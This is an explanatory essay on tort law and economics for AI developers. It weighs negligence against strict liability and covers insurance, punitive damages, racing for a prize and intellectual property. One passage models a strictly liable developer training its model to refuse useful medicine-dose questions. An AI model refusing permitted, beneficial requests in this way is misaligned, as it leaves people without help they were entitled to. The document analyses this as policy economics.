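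Shavell's 1980 paper gives the general version. Let *y* be the activity level, *l*(*x*) the expected loss per unit of activity, and *a*(*x*, *y*) the value of the activity to the injurer after paying for care. Society wants to maximise

*a*(*x*, *y*) − *y*·*l*(*x*).

Under strict liability the injurer pays for the losses it causes, so it chooses the level of activity that maximises its benefit minus those losses. Under negligence a careful injurer pays for none of them, so it increases its activity until doing more brings it no further benefit. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim, although each trip puts pedestrians at some risk.

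The same thing happens through the price when the injurer sells something. Careful taxi companies that owe nothing for the remaining accidents can charge lower fares, so people take too many taxis. Similarly, the price of a subscription to a carefully tested AI model would leave out strangers' expected losses, and customers would use the model for tasks that are not worth the risk.

A court can partly correct this by requiring more care than would otherwise be best. Suppose a developer has three possible uses for its model, worth $9 million, $4 million and $3 million to it, each with the costs and risks in the first table. Only the first is worthwhile for society. If the legal standard is moderate care, the developer goes ahead with all three and society loses $2 million. If the standard is high care, the two smaller uses become unprofitable, and society gains $2 million from the first. Under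 strict liability, society gains $3 million, because the developer keeps only the first use and doesn't overspend on care. Shavell shows, under fairly weak assumptions, that the best negligence standard is stricter than the efficient level of care, because the stricter standard deters uses that aren't worthwhile for society.

Care and activity may also be harder to separate than this suggests. *A Revised Model of Unilateral Accidents* argues that due care generally has to be set together with the best activity level. For example, much of the cost of testing a model is the same for one million customers as for two million. If doubling the customers in the first table doubled the chance of harm at each level of care but left the cost of care unchanged, no care would cost society $20 million, moderate care $10 million and high care $9 million. The right standard for the smaller release would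 then be too low for the larger one. A bigger reward could lead to more care by encouraging a bigger release, but only if the developer's liability share were high enough (above 0.75 in this case).

Negligence also fails to encourage care that a court cannot observe. Shavell (2018), in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, gives the example of texting while driving, which a victim may never be able to prove. A court could probably find out whether an AI developer ran a standard set of tests, but it would have more trouble finding out whether an engineer read the worrying results properly. A strictly liable developer has a reason to make sure the engineer reads them properly, even if a court could not check.

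All of this concerns strangers, such as the competitor accused in the consulting report. For customers, Shavell's 1980 paper finds that liability adds nothing when they know how dangerous each seller is. Diners who know that a restaurant saves money on hygiene will avoid it. But if they know only how risky restaurants are on average, a clean restaurant can't charge more than a dirty one, and without liability none will spend enough on hygiene. Buyers of AI systems seem closer to the second case. They can compare capabilities fairly easily, but few could say which model is least likely to produce a false accusation.

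### Benefits that the developer does not receive

Strict liability kept a useful system off the market when the developer received half the benefit, and negligence let through a harmful one when the developer received all of it. This suggests that the better rule depends on how much of the benefit goes to other people. Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, makes the point with an equation from Cooter and Porat:

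*m* − *qd* = *b* − *ph*.

One more unit of activity brings the developer its reward *m*, minus damages *d* times the chance *q* of having to pay them. The same unit brings society the benefit *b* minus the expected harm *ph*. When these two amounts are equal, the developer chooses the level of activity that is best for society. If the developer receives the whole benefit, *m* equals *b*, so its expected damages *qd* should equal the expected harm *ph*.

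Rearranging gives *qd* = *ph* − (*b* − *m*), so expected damages should equal the expected harm minus the benefit that others receive for free. In the half-reward case, a careful release carries $4 million of expected harm and gives others $4.5 million of benefit, so the ideal charge is −$500,000. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing, which is $500,000 too much. Under strict liability, it pays $4 million, which is $4.5 million too much. If the developer received the whole $9 million of benefit, the ideal charge would be $4 million, the same amount it pays under strict liability.

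Hylton concludes that negligence suits activities whose external benefits roughly balance their external risks, and strict liability suits those whose risks far outweigh their benefits. He thinks the common law already mostly follows this pattern. Cooter and Porat treated driving as an activity with no external benefits and proposed to discourage it with heavier damages. Hylton replies that drivers protect one another, because robbers prefer empty roads, but he doesn't estimate how large this benefit is.

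In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), Hylton adds that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on whether people impose similar risks on each other, as drivers do. The AI developer and the competitor in the consulting example do not impose similar risks on each other. Under Hylton's theory, the case for applying negligence to AI therefore depends on the benefits that developers fail to capture, such as the $40,000 gained by the department that read the consulting report for free.

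Lowering the award for each accident under strict liability could bring a careful developer's expected damages down to the ideal charge, but Hylton warns that some changes of this sort could eliminate the incentive to take care. In the half-reward case, the award would have to fall to zero, so a careless developer would also pay nothing and would stop testing. Negligence avoids this problem because it reduces damages only for careful developers.

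### Custom and the innovator

Judges often assess care by asking what others in the same trade do, and seldom calculate *p*(*x*). Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that this reliance on custom penalises anyone who finds a better way. In their example, a doctor named Jane invents a way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries after car accidents. Her method permanently injures 2 percent of patients, while the customary one injures 5 percent at the same cost. Yet doctors who adopt her method may have to compensate every patient it injures, while those who follow custom may defeat every lawsuit.

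If each method were used on a thousand patients and damages were $200,000 per injury, the customary method would injure 50 people and its users would pay no damages, while Jane's would injure 20 and its users would pay $4 million. Jane might also struggle even to present the case for her method, because many American states follow the Frye doctrine, a rule of evidence that excludes expert testimony outside the scientific consensus.

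An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose that moderate care in the worked example is the industry's usual testing, and that a new monitoring technique would lower the chance of harm from 4 to 3 percent for the same $2 million. If a court treated any departure from custom as negligent, the developer would keep the usual testing, because it would cost only $2 million, while the new technique would cost $5 million in care and expected damages. Under strict liability the developer would switch, because the usual testing would cost $6 million and the new technique would still cost $5 million.

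Parchomovsky and Stein propose that courts either stop relying on custom and compare costs and benefits directly, or give innovations the same standing as custom. The first remedy is Hand's test, so they object to courts' reliance on custom, not to negligence in principle. They concede that custom makes verdicts more predictable and protects defendants from the whims of juries, and that an innovation much better than existing methods will probably reach the market anyway.

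Their argument bears on current proposals by several legal scholars to hold AI developers to a professional standard of care modelled on medical malpractice. Custom counts more in malpractice law than in any other branch of law, and AI testing methods change much faster than surgical ones. A standard based on what most developers did two years ago could penalise the developers doing the most to improve on those practices.

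### Negligence or strict liability for foundation models

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence, with reforms, as the main liability rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability prefer a stricter rule. Ramakrishnan's central argument, which is close to Hylton's, is that developers capture only part of the value of these models because the models have so many uses, while strict liability would make developers bear the full cost.

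An English judge gave the traditional answer in Powell v. Fall (1880), writing that a dangerous machine "ought to be suppressed" if its owner's reward will not pay for the damage. The test should compare the damage with the benefit to everyone, not just the owner. In the half-reward case, the developer's $4.5 million reward would not cover the $6 million cost of care and harm, but suppressing the system would cost society $3 million.

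Shavell and Weil would solve this with subsidies. If the government pays developers for the benefits that go to others, it can make them strictly liable for harm without driving useful systems off the market. A grant of just over $1.5 million would be enough in the half-reward case.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could estimate such benefits for a technology with so many uses. He also points out that a general grant would not affect decisions about particular features. Suppose that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine produces $3 million of benefit, brings the developer only $500,000 in extra subscriptions, and causes $1 million of expected harm even with due care. Society gains $2 million, but a strictly liable developer loses $500,000 and will train its model to refuse. A general grant of $10 million would not change this, because the developer could keep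 the money and still refuse. The grant would have to reward the answers. The argument seems right, although developers whose models refuse too much also lose customers, so they probably capture more of the value of a good answer than the example assumes.

Misuse raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for releasing a model that teaches well, and he thinks virtually no court would accept that.

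Some defenders of strict liability would limit it to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that courts would struggle to draw the line. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software helps criminals attack networks and helps defenders repair them, and as more developers offer such systems, releasing another may help defenders more than criminals. Under Hylton's test, though, strict liability seems to fit pathogen design better than finding software flaws, which has large external benefits. Letting the general public design pathogens has few such benefits and could cause enormous harm.

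American courts might refuse to apply strict liability anyway. They generally impose it for dangerous activities only if the activities are also uncommon. In a 2018 paper, Shavell wrote that he could not find this restriction in any other country, and he thinks it is a clear mistake. If one company should be strictly liable for a dangerous activity, so should each of a thousand companies that do the same thing, and their total harm is larger. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI abilities to spread to many developers, and the more common they became, the harder it would be to apply strict liability to them.

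He would change negligence law by having courts recognise a duty to guard against AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Currently, if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may get nothing, because negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. The new duty might even help the competitor in the consulting example, if a court regarded an invented accusation as close enough to deliberate defamation.

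Under his other reform, when a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, such as by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, the victim's family could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it was careful. The reform would bring negligence closer to strict liability for the worst failures. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for those, though he sees some disadvantages, including weaker incentives for care when the damages would exceed the developer's assets.

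Weil argues that negligence has a deeper flaw. Courts ask whether the defendant omitted a reasonable precaution, but with advanced AI there may be no such precaution, because nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent some harmful behaviour. A developer could therefore take every known precaution, release a dangerous model and owe nothing for the harm it causes. As with the $5 million system, the developer would lose nothing from the release even though it was a net loss to everyone else.

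Ramakrishnan answers that the decision to release can itself be negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In the lawsuits so far, developers have said they took reasonable precautions.

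The drug ruling shows that courts can judge some decisions about activity, but a drug that nobody should take is an easy case. It would be much harder to show that a developer was negligent in releasing a model six months too early or to twice as many customers as was wise, because the court would have to weigh benefits spread across millions of users who are not in the courtroom. Weil's criticism therefore seems to hold for most ordinary choices about scale and timing, even if Ramakrishnan is right about the most reckless releases.

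Weil also thinks that victims would struggle to prove that carelessness caused their injury. Suppose that the $2 million of care in the worked example lowered the chance of harm from 10 to 6 percent, instead of to 4, and was still well worth its price. Six out of ten accidents at the careless developer would have happened even with that care, so no victim could show that carelessness was more likely than not the cause. If courts required that proof, the developer would owe nothing. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when a defendant was clearly negligent. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), the court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

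Developers can also make harm harder to trace by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what each customer did with it. But anyone can run a copy of a published model in private, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Publishing may therefore lower the developer's effective *s*. In the base example, a fall from 1 to 0.3 would be enough to make a strictly liable developer stop taking care. Under negligence, Ramakrishnan argues, choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason would at least make a court more likely to find the developer careless.

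Under either rule, developers may avoid investigating or publicising dangers because plaintiffs can use the evidence in court. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would probably make this worse, because a developer could no longer use thorough testing as a defence. He concludes that liability has to be combined with regulation, under which the government or independent experts check, before anyone is hurt, how developers investigate and reduce risks.

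## When the size of the reward also changes care

The reward share had no effect on care only because we assumed that the developer earned the same amount however careful it was and could pay any damages it owed. For real developers, one of these assumptions is often false. A small company can't pay for a $100 million accident, and a large one may lose a market to a rival while it runs its tests. If either assumption fails, a bigger reward can make a developer more or less careful. Some developers with no liability will also pay for tests because their customers want them.

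### Developers that cannot pay

A failure in the base example costs third parties $100 million. A developer with $20 million can lose at most that amount, whatever a court awards, so its effective liability share is 0.2. Its expected costs are $2 million without care and $2.8 million with moderate care, including the cost of tests, so it skips the tests. Suppose it then keeps its profits for a few years and its assets reach $40 million. Its liability share rises to 0.4, and its expected costs become $4 million without care and $3.6 million with moderate care. The developer starts testing, although neither the law nor the technology has changed.

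Shavell (1986) proved the general version in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and above some level of assets, its care rises with them. The problem is milder under negligence. In the example, the liability thresholds of one third for strict liability and one fifth for negligence correspond to assets of about $33 million and $20 million.

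Poor injurers also take on too many risky activities. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. Similarly, a developer with $20 million in assets would release an untested system that brought it $5 million, because it would keep $3 million after expected damages, even though society would lose $5 million.

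The reward from a system can add to what the developer stands to lose. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) notes that if victims can collect from an injurer's gains as well as its existing assets, the injurer will generally take more care. The $20 million developer would then test any system that brought in more than about $13 million. The reward has this effect only if the money is still there when the victims sue. A company that pays out its profits to shareholders every year, or holds its valuable property in a separate firm, can have a very large income and still test nothing.

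Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, applies the problem to AI that develops in ways its designers did not intend. If the people and companies behind such a system can't pay for the harm it causes, liability may neither deter carelessness nor compensate the victims. Kovac therefore favours safety regulation that applies before any harm occurs, and opposes giving AI systems legal personality. Shavell's model provides a good reason to oppose it. A system that was a legal person but owned nothing would have a liability share of zero, and if victims could sue only the system, its developer's share would be zero too.

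Kovac's hazards combine two separate problems, though, because whether a developer can pay for an accident doesn't depend on whether anyone foresaw it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan draw a related distinction between injurers who can't pay and injurers whom nobody catches, two groups that earlier writers had treated as the same. Either problem can bring *s* down to 0.2, but they need different remedies. If victims can trace only one accident in five to a developer with $1 billion, a court can restore its incentives by awarding five times the harm. The same award against the $20 million developer changes nothing, because it would already lose everything it had.

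### Compulsory insurance

A developer that can't pay its full liability has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover at a fair price would cost the careful $20 million developer $4 million a year, and four fifths of that premium would pay for losses it would never have borne.

Now suppose the law requires full cover and the insurer can see how carefully the developer works. The premium is $10 million without tests and $4 million with them, so the developer spends $2 million on tests to save $6 million. It then releases the system only if its reward exceeds the $6 million it pays for the premium and tests together, which is the right decision when it receives the whole benefit. The insurance therefore leads a developer with too little money to cover the harm to make the same choices as one that could.

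If the insurer can't see how much care the developer takes, the same requirement can reduce that care. Suppose the $40 million developer, which was testing voluntarily, has a system worth $12 million. Once the insurer pays for every accident and charges the same premium whether or not the developer tests, the developer has no reason to test. The insurer expects this and charges $10 million. The developer still releases the system, untested, and society gains $2 million instead of $6 million.

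Much therefore depends on what an insurer can observe. *Insuring emerging risks*, a 2025 report, gives the insurance industry "a pivotal role" in managing AI risks. An insurer could demand test results and inspect safeguards before it sets a price but, like a court, it would struggle to judge what the staff do with those results. It also has no past claims to work from for a kind of accident that has never happened.

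Where insurers can't judge care, Shavell shows that a minimum level of assets may be better. In the example, a $35 million minimum would admit only developers with enough at stake to test voluntarily, without anyone having to inspect them. It would also exclude the $20 million developer, even if it had a very useful system and was willing to pay for the harm it was likely to cause. Lawmakers could instead extend liability to a parent company or an investor, which works best if that party can see what the developer is doing and insist on more care.

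Regulation of the kind Kovac favours can make a developer with little money test its systems. But, as under negligence, a developer that tests as required could still profit from releasing a system that costs society more than it is worth.

### Damages for near misses

Even a developer with $1 billion is judgment-proof if its system could cause $100 billion of harm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to charge for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. AXRP, a podcast that interviewed him in 2024, describes these smaller cases as "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

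Suppose an untested system has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 million incident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Moderate care costs $2 million and cuts both chances by 60 percent. Under ordinary damages, a developer worth $1 billion would save only about $660,000 in expected payments by taking care, so it doesn't, although care would prevent more than $6 million of expected harm. The developer couldn't pay the other $99 billion of harm from a catastrophe. A court could make up for this by adding $99 million to the award for each smaller incident, since the smaller incident is a thousand times as likely. Care would then save the developer $6.6 million in expected payments.

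A catastrophe may come without any smaller incident before it. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his own summary of the proposal, Weil accepts that the proposal can deter only large disasters that go with likelier small ones. A developer might also learn to prevent only the small incidents. A $1 million filter that halved them would save it more than $5 million in damages and could leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Weil would therefore set damages according to how far preventing the small harm also prevents the large one. That is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate something on which experts disagree by large factors. If the court in the example underestimated the chance of catastrophe by a factor of ten, the developer would go back to skipping the tests.

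Punitive damages also do little about small companies, since the $20 million developer couldn't pay $109 million for the incident either. Weil's full package, presented in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, therefore includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. But Shavell points out that firms can't buy insurance against certain civil penalties. If the law also barred insurance for punitive damages, the compulsory insurance wouldn't cover the risk those damages were meant to price.

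*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to van der Merwe and colleagues, who give liability a smaller role, mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Whether liability or regulation should have the larger role probably depends on the hazard. AI agents that break into computers are likely to cause many small break-ins before a huge one, so courts would have cases to work with. An engineered pathogen might cause enormous harm with no smaller incidents first, so the argument for regulation is much stronger there.

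### Racing for a prize

Testing takes time, and being first to market can be worth a great deal. Let *R* be the prize for winning and *d* the amount by which moderate care lowers a developer's chance of winning it. For a strictly liable developer that can pay in full, care saves $6 million in expected damages, so it is worthwhile only if

$6 million > $2 million + *dR*.

If *d* is 10 percentage points, a $50 million prize makes the developer drop the tests, because running them would reduce its expected winnings by $5 million. The break-even prize is $40 million. It falls to $10 million with a liability share of 0.5, and rises to $80 million under negligence because a careful developer then avoids the whole $10 million of expected damages.

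Dropping the tests is usually bad for everyone else. The untested system adds $6 million of expected harm to strangers, whereas losing to a rival with an equally good product only changes who gets the prize.

The race can also leave the developers worse off. Suppose two equally matched developers compete for the $50 million. If both take care, each expects half the prize minus $6 million, or $19 million. If one drops its tests, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent and it expects $20 million. The other then does the same, their chances return to 50 percent, and each expects $15 million. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this as a race to the bottom, which could continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

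Making developers pay for all the harm they cause does not end the race, since both developers in the example already do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) helps explain why. Its model separates the effects of impatience, the risk a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Full liability corrects for the imposed risk but not for the contest. A court could offset the contest in the example by setting damages about 17 percent above the harm, but it would have to know *R* and *d*.

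In the base example, the harm falls on strangers and the developer keeps its prize, but published race models often make a different assumption about who suffers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which several teams each choose a level of safety, and less safety improves a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If disaster happens, every team gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, so *e* measures how much worse losing is than winning.

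Multiplying all of Armstrong's payoffs by ten would not change any team's choice, because the value lost in a disaster would grow along with the value of winning. Teams cut safety because of the gap between winning and losing. If *e* is zero, losers do as well as the winner and nobody has a reason to take risks. A windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share very large profits, lowers the winner's reward and narrows the gap, which should make the race safer.

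The base example changes if an accident also takes away the prize. Suppose *d* is only 3 percentage points. A developer with a 60 percent chance of winning would win and keep the prize 54 percent of the time without tests and 54.7 percent of the time with them, so a larger prize gives it more reason to be careful. For a developer with a 30 percent chance, tests would lower the figure from 27 percent to 25.9 percent, so a larger prize makes it less careful. This developer has less to protect and loses a bigger fraction of its chances by slowing down.

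*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for that difference. Participants played a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove unsafe choices. A game is very different from a company's decision-making, but the result suggests that the developer in second place may be the one to worry about.

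In the race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. After a hidden number of rounds, the leader wins 100 but may then lose everything. The chance of that loss depends on how many unsafe steps it took. A company that finishes behind never faces this risk, however reckless it was.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also makes reckless developers lose their own gains if disaster strikes, and counts speed as a further benefit. With a $100 million prize and a race that takes 100 rounds at the safe pace, two safe developers each earn an average of $500,000 a round from the prize. A developer that skips safety and works 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival earns $1.5 million a round if it avoids disaster. Ignoring the smaller payments during the race, safety is the better choice only if the chance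 of disaster exceeds two thirds.

These games have no outside victims, so they probably understate the problem for the competitor in the consulting example. Even a player who could lose everything often gains by taking the risk, and a developer that expects strangers to bear the loss has even less reason to slow down.

### Customers who will pay for safety

Suppose instead that the $100 million loss would fall on the developer's own customers, and that they can see how carefully it tested. The system is worth $9 million to them, not counting losses. After moderate care they would still expect $4 million of losses, so they would pay up to $5 million for it. They would pay nothing for the untested version. A developer that can charge the full $5 million spends $2 million on care and makes $3 million, even without liability. For this reason, Shavell concludes that insurance and asset requirements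 tend to be undesirable when a firm harms only customers who know the risk.

The reward share now affects care directly. Moderate care makes the system worth $6 million more to its buyers. A developer recovers the cost of its tests only if it keeps more than a third of that increase, and otherwise it will skip them.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this mechanism in a supply chain where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancellations. Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or penalties, but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then add their own safety training before competing for travellers.

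An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ.

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce. *N* is the effective amount of safety data, which combines the agency's own examples *k* and the provider's examples *n*. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as data grows. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than its own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the agency's.

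Each agency has a target for *N* and collects enough examples to make up the difference between that target and what the provider supplies. If the target is 150 and the provider's data is worth 100 examples, the agency collects 50. More reward clearly leads to more care here, because a bigger market raises the target. The same training prevents accidents over more sales. When β equals 1, a market four times as large doubles the target.

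Competition leads each agency to spend more on safety than would be best for the agencies' joint profits, because a safer agency has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. With two agencies selling similar holidays (0.8 on Tsoy's scale of similarity from 0 to 1), the formulas give a target about 29 percent above that level. But competition also leaves each agency with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety. With five such agencies, each one's target is about 20 percent lower than with two.

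The provider may spend too little on training even though the training helps every agency. It bargains over fees after it has paid for the training. With equal bargaining power and a subscription fee, it bears the whole cost but gets only about half of what the agencies gain. Together the agencies would be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that making the provider legally responsible for part of the agencies' existing accident costs wouldn't change safety, because the provider would raise its fee by the same amount.

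Tsoy compares several remedies, assuming that audits work perfectly.

| Policy | Effect on total safety | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the agencies' systems | Rises if the standard is above what they would reach anyway | Agencies pay more, and may give up AI if the standard is too strict |
| Audit of the provider's model | Never falls, but may not rise | Provider may leave the market if the standard is too strict |
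| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Fall |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the money goes to the right party | Rise, at public expense |

An audit of the provider can leave total safety unchanged. If the audit made the provider raise its 10,000 examples to 14,400, its data would be worth 120 to each agency instead of 100. The agencies would then cut their own collection from 50 examples to 30, and total safety would stay at 150. Fines that doubled *b*, or a subsidy that halved the agencies' training costs, would raise the target from 150 to about 212. Subsidies to the agencies work only while they do some of the training themselves. If the provider already does all of it, the money should go to the provider.

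None of this protects the competitor in the consulting example. Its $300,000 loss affects the market for AI only if the consulting firm has to pay damages or a fine, or its reputation suffers. Otherwise the firm will pay no more for a model that avoids false accusations against strangers, and it may prefer one that refuses fewer requests. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the victims would be strangers.

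Safer products can even do more harm in total. In an extension that counts uncompensated harm to consumers, Tsoy finds that safety training lowers the agencies' costs and so increases their sales. If much of the harm can't be removed by training, the extra sales expose more consumers to it.

### When a bigger reward helps

The three mechanisms fit into one condition for the base example. In millions of dollars, moderate care is worthwhile for the developer when

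0.06*L* + *v* > 2 + *dR*.

*L* is what an accident would cost the developer, and *v* is the extra revenue it earns from customers who value the tests. Suppose a developer has $30 million to lose, no rivals, and customers who don't care about strangers. The left side is 1.8, so it doesn't test. If it earns another $10 million in profit and keeps the money where victims can claim it, the left side rises to 2.4 and the developer starts testing. If it pays the $10 million to shareholders, the left side stays at 1.8 and it still doesn't test. If the $10 million is instead a prize for arriving first, with *d* at 10 percentage points, the right side rises to 3 and the developer has even less reason to test.

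For harm to strangers, *v* is usually close to zero. A bigger reward then increases care if an accident would take the reward away and the tests cause little delay. It reduces care if the developer could keep the money after an accident and has to hurry to get it. Lawmakers can change the delay as well as the liability. If they require every competitor to run the same tests before release, no one gains a lead by skipping them and *d* falls towards zero, provided that rivals in other countries follow the rule too.

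## Why intellectual property pays for benefits but does not charge for harms

Law creates part of the prize that developers compete for. A patent or copyright raises its owner's reward share by letting the owner charge for something that others could otherwise copy, but it does not make the owner pay for harm. A developer who patents a method of training chatbots can collect royalties from every company that uses it, but owes nothing under patent law if one of those chatbots defames somebody.

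### Cheap copying

Any number of people can use the same piece of information at once, and it is hard to stop them. Lee (2022), in *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry*, gives the example of a drug that costs Merck $2.6 billion to develop and bring to market (a disputed estimate of the usual cost). If rivals could copy the formula for free, competition would push the price down towards the cost of making the pills. Merck would expect never to recover the $2.6 billion, so it wouldn't develop the drug. For up to twenty years, a patent stops others from making or selling the drug without Merck's permission. Copyright protects books, films and software in a similar way, and lasts much longer.

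Under this arrangement, some people go without. Generic drugs eventually sell for 80 to 85 percent less than the patented originals, so a patient who could afford $20 but not $100 has to wait for the patent to expire. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) cites studies that found copyright both encouraged creative work by raising authors' pay and reduced access to existing works and their reuse in new ones.

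Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argues that creators need to recover their costs but have no economic claim to the full social benefit of their work. Suppose a software company spends $10 million on each project and one in four succeeds. It has to earn about $40 million from each success to cover its costs. If a success is worth $100 million to society, a right that let the company collect all of it would cost customers another $60 million for a product the company would have made anyway. Lee reports that Frischmann and Lemley go further and argue that giving a patent holder complete control over every use of an invention would lower welfare.

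The reward a developer needs also depends on liability. In the base example, where a careful release brings $9 million of benefit, a careful developer under a negligence rule has to cover only its $2 million of tests, so it needs a reward share of 0.22. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $4 million in damages and needs a share of 0.67. Lemley's argument therefore doesn't imply any fixed share, and a legislature that made developers strictly liable might have to let them keep more of the benefit.

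### Tort law upside-down

In *Copyright as Tort's Mirror Image* (2003), the legal scholar Wendy Gordon suggests that law students begin by thinking of copyright as "tort law upside-down". Tort law discourages wasteful harm by making people bear some of the cost they impose on others, while copyright encourages useful work by letting authors capture some of the benefit they give others.

The comparison also explains some of copyright's limits. In tort law, careless victims may collect less, which gives potential victims a reason to be careful. Copyright similarly gives later authors a reason to build on earlier ones, because nobody can own an idea. A novelist can stop people from copying her chapters about a school for wizards, but not from writing their own books about one.

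Gordon thinks the analogy is imperfect because it leaves out the structure of creative industries and the fact that creative works are public goods. A wrecked car is a loss to its owner, but a million people can read a book without using it up, and charging them keeps some of them from reading it. Gordon adds that people find gratitude easier than forgiveness, so unpaid benefits may build a community where unpaid harms would not. Programmers who share code often get help in return, while a factory that covers a nearby town in soot gains no goodwill there.

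These differences are a reason to tolerate unrewarded benefits more readily than uncompensated harms. A reward share below 1 does little damage once a creator has covered its costs, but a strictly liable developer with a liability share below 1 may skip tests that are well worth doing.

### No general right to be paid

A man who floods his neighbour's cellar owes her damages, but if he plants a garden that adds $10,000 to the value of her house, she owes him nothing. In *Negative liability* (2009), Dari-Mattiacci finds this puzzling because harms and benefits to others pose symmetrical problems for social welfare. In theory, those who gain should pay those who produce the benefit, just as those who cause harm pay their victims. He calls such a rule negative liability and points out that no general version of it exists.

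He explains its absence by features of negative liability that concern intent, incentives and evidence. The consulting example shows how each could cause trouble.

People might produce benefits just to bill for them, whereas nobody causes accidents in order to pay damages. The consulting firm could send its report to 500 departments that hadn't asked for it and demand a share of whatever they saved. Someone who intends to help can usually offer a contract first, which the other side can refuse, but accident victims seldom get that choice.

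If recipients had to pay for the full benefit they receive, they would have no incentive to seek it. The department that read the report for free gained $40,000. If it had to pay all $40,000 in return, it would have no reason to read the report, and the benefit would be lost.

The competitor that lost $300,000 will search its accounts for evidence of the loss and present it in court. The department has a strong reason not to disclose what it saved, and the consulting firm would struggle to find out.

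The law has narrower devices instead of a general rule. One is restitution, which in some situations makes people give up a benefit they gained at someone else's expense. In an older article that accompanies her 2003 piece, Gordon asks why copyright makes people pay for benefits more readily than restitution does. Part of her answer is that bargaining costs and the threat to personal autonomy differ between the two. A copyright owner sets a price for a book, so no court has to work out how much each reader enjoyed it, and anyone who doesn't want it can leave it in the shop and owe nothing.

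The same is true of the fees AI developers charge for access. Developers capture only part of the benefit through these fees, but they can collect them without anyone proving how large the benefit was.

### What landowners owe and patent holders don't

Lee argues that patents let inventors capture a meaningful share of the benefits of their inventions but do almost nothing about the harms. This is a problem for the economist Harold Demsetz's theory that property rights, in patents as in land, arise to internalise both positive and negative externalities.

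Land ownership leads owners to take account of at least some of the harm they cause. A farmer who overgrazes his field ruins his own pasture, so he has a reason to hold back. A landowner who dams a river can negotiate with the neighbour downstream, because each knows who owns what. If a refinery fills the neighbourhood with fumes, the neighbours can sue under nuisance law, which forbids owners to interfere unreasonably with other people's use of their land.

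Lee finds no good equivalent in patents. Nobody can use up a chemical formula. Because a patent expires, its holder has a reason to exploit the invention quickly and little reason to wait and study its effects. Negotiation is hopeless when there are many victims. Lee cites a White House estimate that self-driving vehicles threaten 2.2 to 3.1 million American driving jobs. The drivers would have to pool their money and strike deals with many manufacturers and patent holders, and the last company to agree could hold out for an enormous sum. Every patent holder would also have to promise to sue anyone else who used its invention.

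Patent holders have no duty like the one in nuisance law either. American courts once refused patents on immoral inventions, and a judge in 1817 gave the example of an invention "to facilitate private assassination". This doctrine has little force today.

Lee notes that a patent holder can collect from people who use the invention in ways the holder never foresaw, and even from people who invented the same thing independently. If the reward extends that far, it seems consistent to extend some of the responsibility too, even if inventing something harms nobody and only using it does. This is a reasonable point about fairness but a weaker one about incentives, because an inventor who can't control how others use the invention can do little to make those uses safer, except sometimes by changing the design.

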